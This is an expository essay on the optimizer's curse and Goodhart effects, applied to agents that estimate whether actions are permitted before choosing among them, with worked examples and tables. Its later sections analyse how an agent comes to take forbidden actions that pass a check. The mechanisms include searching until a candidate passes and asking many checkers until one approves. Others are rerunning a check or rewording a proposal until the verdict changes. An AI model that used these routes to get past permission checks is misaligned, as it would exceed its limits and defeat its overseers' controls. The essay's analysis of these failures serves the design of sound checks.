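# The optimizer's curse applied to estimates of which actions are permitted

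## The optimizer's curse and the choice among permitted actions

The optimizer's curse is a bias that arises when someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option is worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and choosing the top option favors both. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked out its size, and suggested that it might explain why managers grow skeptical of analyses that contain no obvious fault.

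Most writing on the curse concerns value, such as the profit from an investment. But many people, firms and computer programs are allowed to act only within limits that someone else has set, and they have to estimate whether an action is within those limits before taking it. An agent that picks the best-looking action among those that look permitted relies on estimates of both value and permissibility. If selection inflates estimates of value, it may also inflate estimates of how safely an action is within the limits, and the agent may tend to choose forbidden actions.

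### A purchase within the rules

Suppose a village council asks its clerk to buy the most useful used van she can find. The van may cost no more than £12,000 in its first year, including repairs. She looks at thirty vans. For each one, she estimates its *value*, meaning how well it would serve the council's purposes, and its first-year cost, and so how much room it would leave below the limit.

That room is the van's *slack*. An action's slack is how far inside the boundary it lies, so the action is permitted if its slack is zero or more and forbidden if its slack is below zero. A van that actually costs £11,500 over the year has a slack of £500, and one that costs £12,700 has a slack of minus £700. For a rule about noise, slack would be measured in decibels. Some rules have no natural scale, and for those we can give only the probability that an action is permitted.

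The clerk does not observe slack when she buys, so she uses a *permission check*, which is any procedure that estimates slack, or the probability that an action is permitted, and passes or rejects the action. She asks a mechanic what repairs to expect, adds his figure to the asking price, and rejects the van if the sum exceeds £12,000. If the mechanic underestimates the repairs, a van with a slack of minus £700 can pass. A forbidden action that passes the permission check, like this van, is a *false permission*. Among the vans that pass, the clerk buys the one with the highest estimated value. That van is the *selected action*, and it may not resemble a typical van that passed.

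She may be uncertain about what the action will do, such as whether the gearbox will fail before the spring. Even if she knows every bill to the penny, she may also be uncertain about what the rule forbids, such as whether the council meant "cost" to include insurance. A second mechanic could help with the first question and a phone call to the council with the second, but neither would help with both. Both uncertainties cause error in the estimated slack. Misreading "cost" shifts the estimates for all thirty vans by about the same amount, whereas the mechanic's mistakes vary from van to van, and this difference affects the size of the curse.

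This all assumes there is a fact about whether a given van is permitted. Either the wording of the rule settles the matter, or the council would give one definite answer if it knew everything relevant. If a rule is so vague that nothing would settle the case, slack has no true value and an estimate of it cannot be wrong. Smith and Winkler make a parallel assumption about value. They define the "true value" of an option as the expected value an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. For example, the estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting job, while the true value would cost millions to calculate. The decision analyst Tani objected in 1978 that such a value still depends on what the decision maker knows, and so hardly deserves the word "true". Smith and Winkler acknowledge this objection but keep the word because they consider it the natural one.

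It also matters whether the clerk has misjudged a risk or accepted one. If she correctly believes that a van has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the limit and buys it anyway, she has made no estimation error, though the council might or might not approve of the risk. If she puts the chance at one in a hundred when it is one in ten, she has made an estimation error. The optimizer's curse is a source of such errors, but it does not determine how much risk the council should tolerate.

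### Three options of equal worth

The curse is easiest to see if we ignore the rule and consider only value. There are n options. Option i has a true value μ(i), which the decision maker does not know, and an estimated value V(i), which she does. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that for given true values, the average of V(i) over many repetitions of the analysis equals μ(i). She chooses the option with the highest estimate, and we label that option s, for "selected".

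The *postdecision surprise* is the true value of the chosen option minus its estimated value, μ(s) − V(s). Smith and Winkler, who take the term from Harrison and March (1984), define it with the value the decision maker eventually realizes, because she seldom learns the true value. The realized value scatters around the true one, so the two definitions agree on average. A negative surprise is a disappointment, and the expected disappointment is the average surprise with its sign reversed.

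In their first example, there are three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The estimates are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The options are equally good, so no choice is worse than another. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average is positive because the highest estimate falls below zero only if all three do, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so the chosen option looks better than it is seven times in eight.

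The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of the winning estimate. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate is at most v, then the probability that the highest of n independent estimates is at most v is F(v)ⁿ. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, differentiates this to get the density n·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹·f(v), where f is the density of a single estimate. The factor n·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ is below one for low values of v and above one for high values, so choosing the maximum moves probability from the left of the bell curve to the right. With three options, the factor equals one at about 0.2 standard deviations above the true value.

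The result scales with the error. If the estimates of three equally good options each have a standard deviation of £1,000, the winner's estimate will be £850 too high on average. It also grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
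| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Smith and Winkler tabulated the values up to ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which gives a figure of about twice the standard deviation for thirty options. The distribution above gives more exact figures of 2.04 for thirty options and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten options to a hundred adds about one standard deviation. For normal errors, the figure cannot exceed √(2 ln n) standard deviations, or about 5.3 for a million options. That limit depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. If very large errors are more common, the disappointment can grow much faster with the number of options.

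### Why the bias is unavoidable with unbiased estimates

The theorem behind the examples is more general than they are, and its proof takes two inequalities. Let b be the option that is truly best, and s, as before, the one with the highest estimate. They may or may not be the same option. Then

V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, so μ(b) is at least μ(s). The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than s, so V(b) is at most V(s). Averaged over all the ways the estimates could have come out, the right-hand side is zero, since the estimate of option b is unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, and it is never smaller than the right-hand side, so the average disappointment is zero or more.

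The proof relies on a difference between b, the truly best option, and s, the selected one. The true values alone determine which option is b, so the errors in its estimate average out. Selection depends on the errors, so the estimate of whichever option comes top may be biased even though each option's own estimate is unbiased.

This result needs few assumptions. The errors need not be normally distributed or independent, and some estimates may be far noisier than others. The proof requires only the estimate for the truly best option to be unbiased, not all of them. Since the inequality holds for every possible set of true values, it also holds on average over any probability distribution over those sets.

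One can also write the disappointment out in full:

V(s) − μ(s) = (V(s) − V(b)) + (V(b) − μ(b)) + (μ(b) − μ(s)).

The first term is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the estimate for the truly best option. The middle term averages zero. The last term is the true value lost by choosing an option other than the best. Neither the first nor the last term can be negative, so the expected disappointment is zero only if the truly best option is certain to get the highest estimate. In the example with three equal options, the last term is always zero, so the entire expected disappointment of 0.85 comes from the first.

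Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad, but the estimate of what they will bring is too optimistic. When the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other information, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. This helps when only the ranking matters, but it helps the village clerk less, because whether a van is permitted depends on the level of its slack, and a van that ranks first for slack may still have less than zero.

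### What makes the disappointment larger or smaller

For a given set of errors, the disappointment is largest when all the options have the same true value. The disappointment is the error in the chosen option's estimate, so it cannot exceed the largest of the n errors, and it equals the largest error when the true values are all the same. When the true values differ, an option with a high true value can be chosen even if its error is smaller.

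To see how quickly this helps, Smith and Winkler gave their three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and let the separation Δ grow. The figures for this case in the 2006 paper are wrong, and people still reproduce them; the lecture notes of 2019 do. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, traced the mistake to their simulation model after a consultant had pointed it out, and published new figures:

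| Separation Δ, in standard deviations | Expected disappointment as first published | Corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The disappointment still falls as the options move apart, but it starts higher and falls more slowly. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one almost three times in four, but her estimate for the option she chooses is still more than half a standard deviation too high on average.

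The correction includes no explanation of the simulation error. The old figures are very close to the winning estimate minus the true value of the *best* option, when the true value of the *chosen* option should have been subtracted. That calculation would omit the last part of the three-part sum above. At Δ = 1, the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option by about 0.22 on average, and the decision maker loses about 0.32 more because she sometimes picks a worse option, which gives the corrected total of 0.54. If this reading is right, most of the disappointment at that separation comes from picking the wrong option.

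The second influence is correlation between the errors. Estimates often share an ingredient. For example, all the plans for developing an oil field may rest on one guess about how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two options of equal true value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average. If they always go opposite ways, one estimate is always too high and wins, so the disappointment is the full amount every time. For equally good options with normal errors, a correlation of ρ between every pair of errors multiplies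 the expected disappointment by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half.

Correlation between the *true values* works the other way, because it draws the options closer together and makes them harder to tell apart.

The clerk's doubt about insurance involves a shared error. If she wrongly leaves insurance out, she underestimates the cost of every van by, say, £900, so all thirty estimates of slack are £900 too high, including the one she acts on. Searching through more vans doesn't make this error worse, because it favors no van over another. Correlated errors therefore reduce the error that comes from selection, but not the error that all the estimates share. Shared errors average out only over many different rules that she misreads in different directions, so they don't average out when she buys one van under one rule.

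The third influence is that some estimates are noisier than others. For two options with normal errors, separation, correlation and unequal noise all fit into one formula. Let δ be the difference between the true values, and let θ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, so that θ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. The expected disappointment is then

θ · φ(δ/θ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With two equally good options, independent errors and standard deviations of one, θ is 1.41 and φ(0) is 0.40, which gives the 0.56 in the first table. A larger gap between the true values lowers the result, a higher correlation lowers it through θ, and more noise in either estimate normally raises it.

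When some estimates are noisier than others, the disappointment is also greater on average after choosing a noisier option. If two options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3, each is chosen half of the time. The chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.25 when it is the less noisy one and 2.27 when it is the noisier one. With more options, the noisy ones are also chosen disproportionately often. If there are ten equally good options, nine with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 3, the noisiest is chosen about 31% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were equally likely to be chosen.

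Here the curse can distort the choice as well as the forecast. Suppose the decision maker knows that one option is worth exactly 1, while the other is actually worth 0 but has an estimate with a standard deviation of 2. She picks the worse option 31% of the time, and when she does, its estimate averages 2.28. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule before choosing. This gives noisy estimates less weight and can therefore change which option she chooses.

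### Forerunners and the winner's curse

Others described the effect before it had this name. Brown published a note in the *Journal of Finance* in 1974 on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects, and Harrison and March's 1984 article treated disappointment after a decision as a consequence of how people choose. Gelman recounts that he, Rogard and Lu independently found a version in a 2007 paper on decision trees. In their problem, a decision maker will face one of many situations and must then choose between two options. She estimates both payoffs in each situation and plans to take the option with the higher estimate. Each choice may be sensible, but if she averages the higher estimates to value the whole plan, the result will be too high because each situation adds a small overestimate.

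The best-known relative of the optimizer's curse is the winner's curse in auctions. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* traces the idea to three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who claimed in 1971 that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on their offshore leases. A tract of seabed holds the same oil for whoever wins it. Every company makes its own estimate, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, and the highest of many unbiased estimates is too high on average. The first table applies here. If ten companies make independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of $10 million, the highest is about $15 million too high on average. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* reports that the winner's curse gets worse with more bidders and with more uncertainty about the object's value, both of which also make the optimizer's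 curse worse.

The optimizer's curse, in which one person estimates many objects and takes the one she is most optimistic about, is statistically like an auction in which many people estimate one object and the most optimistic of them gets it. But an auction adds rivals. Thaler (1988) notes that more competitors give a bidder a reason to bid higher, to win at all, and also a reason to bid lower, since winning against many others is stronger evidence that she has overestimated. The village clerk has no rivals and can see all thirty of her own estimates, so she is better placed to notice the effect of selection, provided that she remembers how many vans she looked at.

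### Regressional Goodhart

The optimizer's curse is related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways this can happen. In the simplest, *regressional Goodhart*, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error, so the true quantity falls short of the measure.

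In their model a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and

M = G + noise,

where the noise is normal. The regulator sets a threshold c and treats as permissible every state of the world in which M is at least c. This is a permission check in the sense used above. Read G as true slack and M as estimated slack, set c to zero, and a state with M above zero and G below zero is a false permission.

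Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The noise averages zero among all states, but among states whose measure exceeds zero, the noise and the goal each average 0.56. If the threshold rises to 2, both averages rise to 1.32. A stricter threshold therefore selects better states on average, but the measure also overstates them by more. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect and say that it cannot be avoided with any inexact measure. Their claim is right for a measure built as they describe but too strong for one already corrected for its expected noise, because the average of the goal, given such a measure, can equal the measure.

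The optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart thus describe the same mechanism under two kinds of selection. Smith and Winkler's decision maker keeps only the option with the highest estimate, and their theorem holds for any fixed set of true values, even if there are three options and all have a true value of zero. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator keeps everything above a line, and they claim that the goal will fall predictably short of a high measure across a population of states in which the goal varies. The clerk makes both kinds of selection, first keeping the vans whose estimated slack is above the line and then taking the one with the highest estimated value.

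In both models, errors behave the same way for the top-ranked options as for the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate term, extremal Goodhart, for cases where this is not true because selection has reached states in which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.

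## How the bias enters a judgement of what is permitted

The clerk selects twice, first by the permission check and then by value, and both selections can favor vans whose slack she has overestimated. The vans that pass the check have overestimated slack on average, however she then chooses among them. Choosing by value makes false permissions more frequent only if value is related to slack or to the error in her estimate of it.

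### What passing reveals about the error

Let S be an action's true slack, and let the check estimate it as S + E, where the error E averages zero among actions with the same true slack. The check passes the action if S + E is at least zero, so E must be at least −S. Among actions with the same true slack, the average error of those that pass cannot be lower than the average of all the errors, which is zero, and it is higher if any of the actions fail. Since this is true at every value of S, the check overestimates slack on average among the actions that pass, whatever the mixture of actions.

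Smith and Winkler's theorem concerns the highest of several estimates, but this argument holds even without competing options, as with one van and one limit.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a passing action with slack S has an average error of σ · φ(S/σ) / Φ(S/σ), where φ is the height of the normal curve, as before, and Φ is the area under it to the left. In units of σ, this gives:

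| True slack | Probability of passing | Average error if it passes | Average estimated slack if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| +2 | 97.7% | 0.06 | 2.06 |
| +1 | 84.1% | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 0.37 |

An action far inside the boundary passes almost regardless of its error, so we learn almost nothing about that error from its passing. A forbidden action can pass only if the error is at least as large as its shortfall. If the mechanic's errors have a standard deviation of £700, the van with a slack of minus £700 passes 16% of the time. When it passes, the estimate of its slack is about £1,070 too high on average, so it seems to leave about £370 to spare.

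Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same figure of 1.53 for a different permission check. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions. The system proposes four new wordings, scores them on a small set of test questions, and adopts the best one if it beats the current wording. Here slack is the true improvement in accuracy, so a harmful rewrite has negative slack and ought to fail. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used to choose them. Over 72 rewrites adopted in the first round, the gain on the test set exceeded the gain on those 600 questions by an average of 9.1 percentage points when the test set had 16 questions, 3.2 points when it had 64, and 0.1 points when it had 256. Their statistical model, which allows for both the threshold and the choice of the best of four, predicted 9.0, 3.8 and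 1.3. The agreement holds only on average; on one task with 16 questions, the observed excess was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0.

Passing the check still makes an action more likely to be permitted, even though the check overestimates the slack of the actions it passes. Suppose 10% of the candidates are forbidden and the check correctly classifies 95% of permitted actions and 95% of forbidden ones. Permitted actions that pass make up 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of all candidates, and forbidden actions that pass make up 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The share of forbidden actions therefore falls from 10% among all candidates to 0.5/86, or 0.58%, among those that pass. The chance that the selected action is forbidden may differ from 0.58%, depending on how the agent chooses among the actions that pass.

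### Choosing by value

Suppose first that value is independent of both slack and error. Then the highest-value action that passes is no more likely to be forbidden than any other passing action. The agent chooses a forbidden action 0.58% of the time, whether ten actions passed or ten thousand.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a version of this for software that generates N candidate answers to a problem and submits one at random from those that a verifier accepts. Let s be the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate, and a the probability that a candidate is both accepted and correct. The probability of submitting a correct answer is then

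(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The number of candidates appears only in the second factor, the probability that at least one of them passes. The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are correct, stays the same however long the search goes on.

Now let forbidden actions be worth more. Value has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds, with a mean of 0 for permitted actions and 2 for forbidden ones. At a given value x, forbidden actions are relatively more common than permitted ones by the ratio of the two bell curves at that point, which works out at e^(2x−2). Before we know its value, the odds that a passing action is forbidden are 0.005 to 0.855, or 0.00585. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a passing action of value x are

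0.00585 × e^(2x−2).

| Value of the passing action | Ratio of the curves | Probability that it is forbidden | Same, if both kinds have a mean of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 4% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 55 | 24% | 0.58% |
| 4 | 403 | 70% | 0.58% |
| 5 | 2,981 | 95% | 0.58% |

The check wrongly passes 5% of forbidden actions at every value in the table, but forbidden actions make up more of the candidates at high values. Permitted actions worth 4 are so rare that 98% of the candidates at that value are forbidden before the check. Among those that pass, the share falls to 70%, so an action worth 4 that passes is still more likely to be forbidden than permitted.

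A wider search matters because it finds higher values. If the agent takes the most valuable of n passing actions, we can integrate over the value of the winner to find how often that winner is forbidden:

| Passing actions to choose from | Probability that the selected action is forbidden |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 80% |

If an agent picks the best of a thousand passing actions and estimates its risk at 0.58%, it has made an estimation error, because that figure is right only for a typical passing action. If it correctly calculates the risk as 47% and goes ahead anyway, it has knowingly accepted the risk.

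The effect does not require a difference in averages. Suppose permitted and forbidden actions both have an average value of 0, but the values of forbidden actions are twice as spread out. A passing action of value 4 is then forbidden 54% of the time. Iyengar reaches a similar conclusion for software that submits the candidate with the highest verifier score. As the number of candidates grows, the share of submissions that are correct approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. That share depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect candidates, and it could be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

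The probability that the chosen action is forbidden can also level off or fall as the search widens. If the ratio of forbidden to permitted actions at high values is never more than ten times the overall ratio, the probability in this example never exceeds 5.5%, however wide the search. If forbidden actions are worth 1 less than permitted ones on average, only 0.02% of passing actions with value 3 are forbidden, and searching more widely makes the agent safer.

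Whether the bias enters therefore depends on whether forbidden actions are worth more to the agent, which varies with the rule. The clerk's spending limit is a bad case because better vans tend to cost more. Many limits are like this, since people seldom forbid what nobody wants to do. But a rule against vans with worn brakes mostly excludes vans that the clerk would rank low, so her search for value also tends to steer her away from forbidden vans.

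Value can also be related to the error even when it is unrelated to slack itself. If the mechanic overlooks a worn gearbox, the van looks cheaper to run and also more useful, because the clerk expects it to spend less time in the garage. The van at the top of her list is then disproportionately likely to have a worn gearbox that he overlooked.

### Searching until something passes

The share of passing actions that are forbidden depends on the proportion of candidates that are forbidden, not on how many candidates the agent examines. Suppose 99% of candidates are forbidden and the check is right 95% of the time on both forbidden and permitted actions. Forbidden actions that pass then make up 4.95% of all candidates and permitted ones that pass make up 0.95%, so 84% of passing actions are forbidden.

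With one candidate, the agent ends up with a forbidden action only 5% of the time, because the candidate usually doesn't pass and the agent does nothing. With a hundred candidates, at least one almost always passes, and the agent ends up with a forbidden action 84% of the time. The rate rises only because the agent gives up less often when it searches longer, and the value of the actions plays no part.

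An agent often doesn't know in advance how rare permitted actions are. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this situation with a mixture of easy tasks, on which a generator often produces a correct solution, and hard tasks, on which it seldom does. With the figures used here, the false permission share would be 0.58% on a task where 90% of candidates are permitted and 84% on a task where 1% are. If nine candidates fail before one passes, the task is probably hard, so the agent should trust that pass less than a pass on the first attempt.

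In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models solving mathematical problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took before the verifier had passed one solution and failed another, and had human experts re-examine solutions that passed. The experts judged 28% of these to be false positives on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models that re-examined the solutions gave much lower figures, which also rose with the number of attempts. Problems that needed many attempts tended to be ones with few correct solutions, and the attempts themselves did not make the solutions worse.

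Rewriting instructions is like this after the first round. Hu and Tang found that only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the wording they were meant to replace. If every proposal is harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement error, a single proposal passes 16% of the time. If the errors are also independent, at least one of four passes 50% of the time, and at least one of sixteen passes 94% of the time. In practice, the errors are partly shared because the system compares all the proposals with the same current wording on the same questions, so the chance that at least one passes grows more slowly. A small test set lets more harmful rewrites through because it makes the measurements noisier.

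### Actions on the estimated line

So far the agent has picked from a list, but an agent can often adjust an action bit by bit. If it gains from each step toward the boundary, it will keep going until the estimated slack is zero. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016), a paper on engineering design, notes that the optimal solution usually lies at the boundary of what is allowed.

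If the estimate S + E is exactly zero, then S equals −E, so the action is forbidden whenever the error E is above zero. If the errors are symmetric and the agent has no other information about slack, this happens half the time. A more accurate check makes the violation smaller but no less likely. Other information can change that probability. For example, it is below one half if permitted actions are known to be more common than forbidden ones near the line.

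A check that is right 95% of the time can be right only half the time on the actions an optimizer selects. The 95% is an average over all candidates, most of which may be far from the line between permitted and forbidden actions and so easy to classify.

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, show this in a realistic calculation. They optimized the design of two telecommunication satellites that share a rocket, so that the first satellite would last as long as possible. They ignored uncertainty about quantities such as thruster efficiency, and the resulting design was exactly at its limits on time to reach orbit and on propellant. When they then let the uncertain quantities vary in a simulation, the design broke the time limit in 50.45% of cases and the propellant limit in 50.30%. It never broke the three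 limits that it had stayed well within. Rates close to one half were to be expected, since the simulation assumed normal errors. The result confirms that the simple argument holds in a complicated model, but it does not measure how often real satellites break their limits.

The chance of breaking at least one limit is higher when an action sits exactly at several estimated limits. If the errors are independent, the chance is 75% with two limits and 87.5% with three.

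When researchers have optimized against learned constraints and then checked the results, they have found violation rates such as 49%, 37% and 51% on the three engineering problems in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026), and 33%, 60% and 53% on the three planning problems in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025). Closeness to the line does not seem to fully explain these violations. Thind and colleagues also looked at points that were equally close to the line but that the optimizer had not chosen, and in almost every run the learned constraint was badly overoptimistic more often at the chosen points. We would expect this if value were connected with the error.

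### Poorly understood actions

The check may be much noisier for some actions than for others. Consider a forbidden action with a true slack of −2. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the action passes only when the error is more than two standard deviations above its mean, which happens 2.3% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4, the error needs to be only half a standard deviation above its mean, and the action passes 31% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of action, 93% of the false permissions will be for the noisier kind, which the agent understands poorly.

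Noise makes forbidden actions more likely to pass the check, but it makes permitted actions less likely to pass. A permitted action with a slack of +2 passes 97.7% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and only 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 4. Poorly understood actions are therefore not more likely to pass in general. Both effects make a pass weaker evidence that an action is permitted. If 10% of the actions in each group are forbidden, and forbidden actions have a slack of −2 while permitted ones have +2, then 0.26% of the passing actions are forbidden in the well-understood group and 4.7% in the poorly understood one.

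Now suppose that the two groups are equally large and that the most valuable actions are all in the poorly understood group, perhaps because they are new and nobody has exploited them. Within each group, forbidden actions are worth no more than permitted ones. Of all the actions that pass, 2.2% are forbidden, but an agent that searches widely and takes the most valuable one will select from the poorly understood group, where the figure is 4.7%. The search more than doubles the rate of false permissions, even though value is related only to the size of the error and not to slack.

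This effect has a limit. As the noise becomes very large, the check passes about half of the actions of each kind, and the share of forbidden actions among those that pass approaches 10%, the same as before the check. So unbiased noise can at worst make the check useless. Raising the share above 10% requires something else, such as a connection between value and slack, or a check whose errors run in one direction for some kinds of action.

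### Asking until a checker approves

An agent can also search among verdicts on a single action. Suppose it may submit a proposal to any of 14 checkers, each of which is wrong 5% of the time, and may act as soon as one of them approves. If the checkers' errors are independent, the probability that all 14 reject a forbidden action is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. The agent therefore has a 51% chance of getting the action approved if it keeps asking.

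This is worse than examining 14 different actions once each, because each forbidden action would then still have only a 5% chance of passing. Using 14 checkers raises a forbidden action's chance tenfold, while a permitted action's chance rises only from 95% to nearly 100%. In the example where 10% of candidates are forbidden, the forbidden share of approved actions rises from 0.58% to 5.4% before the agent has compared any values.

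An agent can introduce the same bias without looking for a lenient checker, by rerunning a partly random check after a failure or by repeatedly rewording a proposal in ways that change the verdict but not the action.

The trouble comes from the rule that one approval is enough. If the agent must ask all 14 and needs more than half to approve, a forbidden action succeeds less than once in ten million attempts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that taking the majority of repeated independent checks on the same answer makes the verdict more reliable, while drawing new answers until one passes does not.

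That figure of one in ten million assumes that checkers make errors independently, but real checkers tend to be fooled by the same things. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of math problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Shared errors make it less useful for an agent to ask many checkers in search of one approval, but they also make a majority vote less useful. In the extreme case, 5% of forbidden actions fool every checker and the rest fool none. Each checker still approves 5% of forbidden actions, but a forbidden action has the same 5% chance of passing whether the agent asks one checker or 14, and whether it needs one approval or a majority. In a milder case, 10% of forbidden actions fool each checker half the time and the rest fool none. With 14 checkers, a forbidden action then has a 10% chance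 of getting at least one approval and a 4% chance of getting a majority.

A majority vote can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar shows that, when there are many candidates, this happens exactly when the vote multiplies the rate of false acceptances by a larger factor than the rate of true ones. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

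### When the effect is negligible

The overestimate of slack is tiny if the candidates are far from the boundary compared with the size of the errors. For candidates three standard deviations inside the boundary, it is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation (see the table above). If every van on the clerk's list would cost about £9,000 a year and the mechanic is seldom wrong by more than £1,000, the clerk has nothing to worry about, however many vans she looks at and however she ranks them.

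Precise estimates keep the bias small. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) compares 1,000 candidate solutions by how often each satisfies its constraints in a million random scenarios, and corrects for the likely luck of the best-looking candidate. If all 1,000 candidates truly satisfied the constraints 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 0.07 percentage points too high. With only a thousand scenarios, it would be about 2.2 points too high.

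If some candidates are near the boundary, a simple bound is useful. The selected action can be forbidden only if at least one forbidden action has passed, and the probability of that is at most the expected number of forbidden actions that pass. With N candidates, this number is

N × (share of candidates that are forbidden) × (rate at which the check passes forbidden actions).

The bound holds regardless of how closely value is connected with slack or how the errors are correlated. In the example with 10% forbidden candidates and a 5% error rate, the bound is 0.005 × N. This gives 1% for two candidates and 15% for the clerk's thirty vans, which is too high to ignore. If the check passed only one forbidden action in ten thousand, the bound for thirty vans would be 0.03%, and the clerk could rank them in any way.

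For a million candidates, even that better check gives a bound of ten expected false permissions, which guarantees nothing. The agent is then safe only if value is unrelated to slack and error, or if the forbidden actions are the less valuable ones. The formula must also use the error rate for the candidates the agent examines, which may differ from the rate for the cases used to test the check.

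## When the search reaches unfamiliar actions

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise, so it occurs even if a permission check works equally well on every kind of action. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the search reaches actions unlike the ones from which the agent learned what is permitted. The check may overestimate the slack of every such action.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. The agent's model may rely on a simplification that causes little error on the data it was fitted to but more elsewhere, or a different rule may apply outside those data.

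### Five hundred approved claims

Suppose a company lets a delegate, either a person or a program, buy things on its behalf. The delegate learns what is acceptable from 500 approved expense claims, all for purchases under €200 from suppliers on the company's approved list. The company refused similar claims involving other suppliers, so the delegate concludes that any purchase from an approved supplier is acceptable. It then finds a very useful machine for €50,000 from an approved supplier.

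Perhaps the company's actual rule is that a purchase from an approved supplier may cost up to €5,000. Each of the 500 claims was at least €4,800 under that limit, so price never affected a decision, and a rule that ignores price fits the claims perfectly. The machine is €45,000 over the limit, and the delegate's model is too simple because it leaves out price. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to fitting a low-degree polynomial to data in which the higher-order terms happen to be small.

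Or perhaps the manager does care only about the supplier, but purchases over €10,000 go to the board, which demands three competing bids. The delegate then has the right rule for the manager's decisions but knows nothing about the board's. This is a change of regime, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for.

If the manager had noted how much room each claim left, a better model could have learned the effect of price even from claims under €200, though no model could have learned the board's rule from those claims.

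More claims of the same kind would not help in either case. If the company refused 0.6% of claims like these, it would approve 500 in a row only 5% of the time, so the delegate can be fairly confident that the refusal rate is below 0.6%. With 5,000 approvals in a row, that bound falls to 0.06%. But both bounds apply only to purchases under €200. The rules "any purchase from an approved supplier" and "any such purchase up to €5,000" predict the same decision on every one of these claims, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them are unchanged after 5,000 decisions. A single refused claim for €6,000 would eliminate the first rule.

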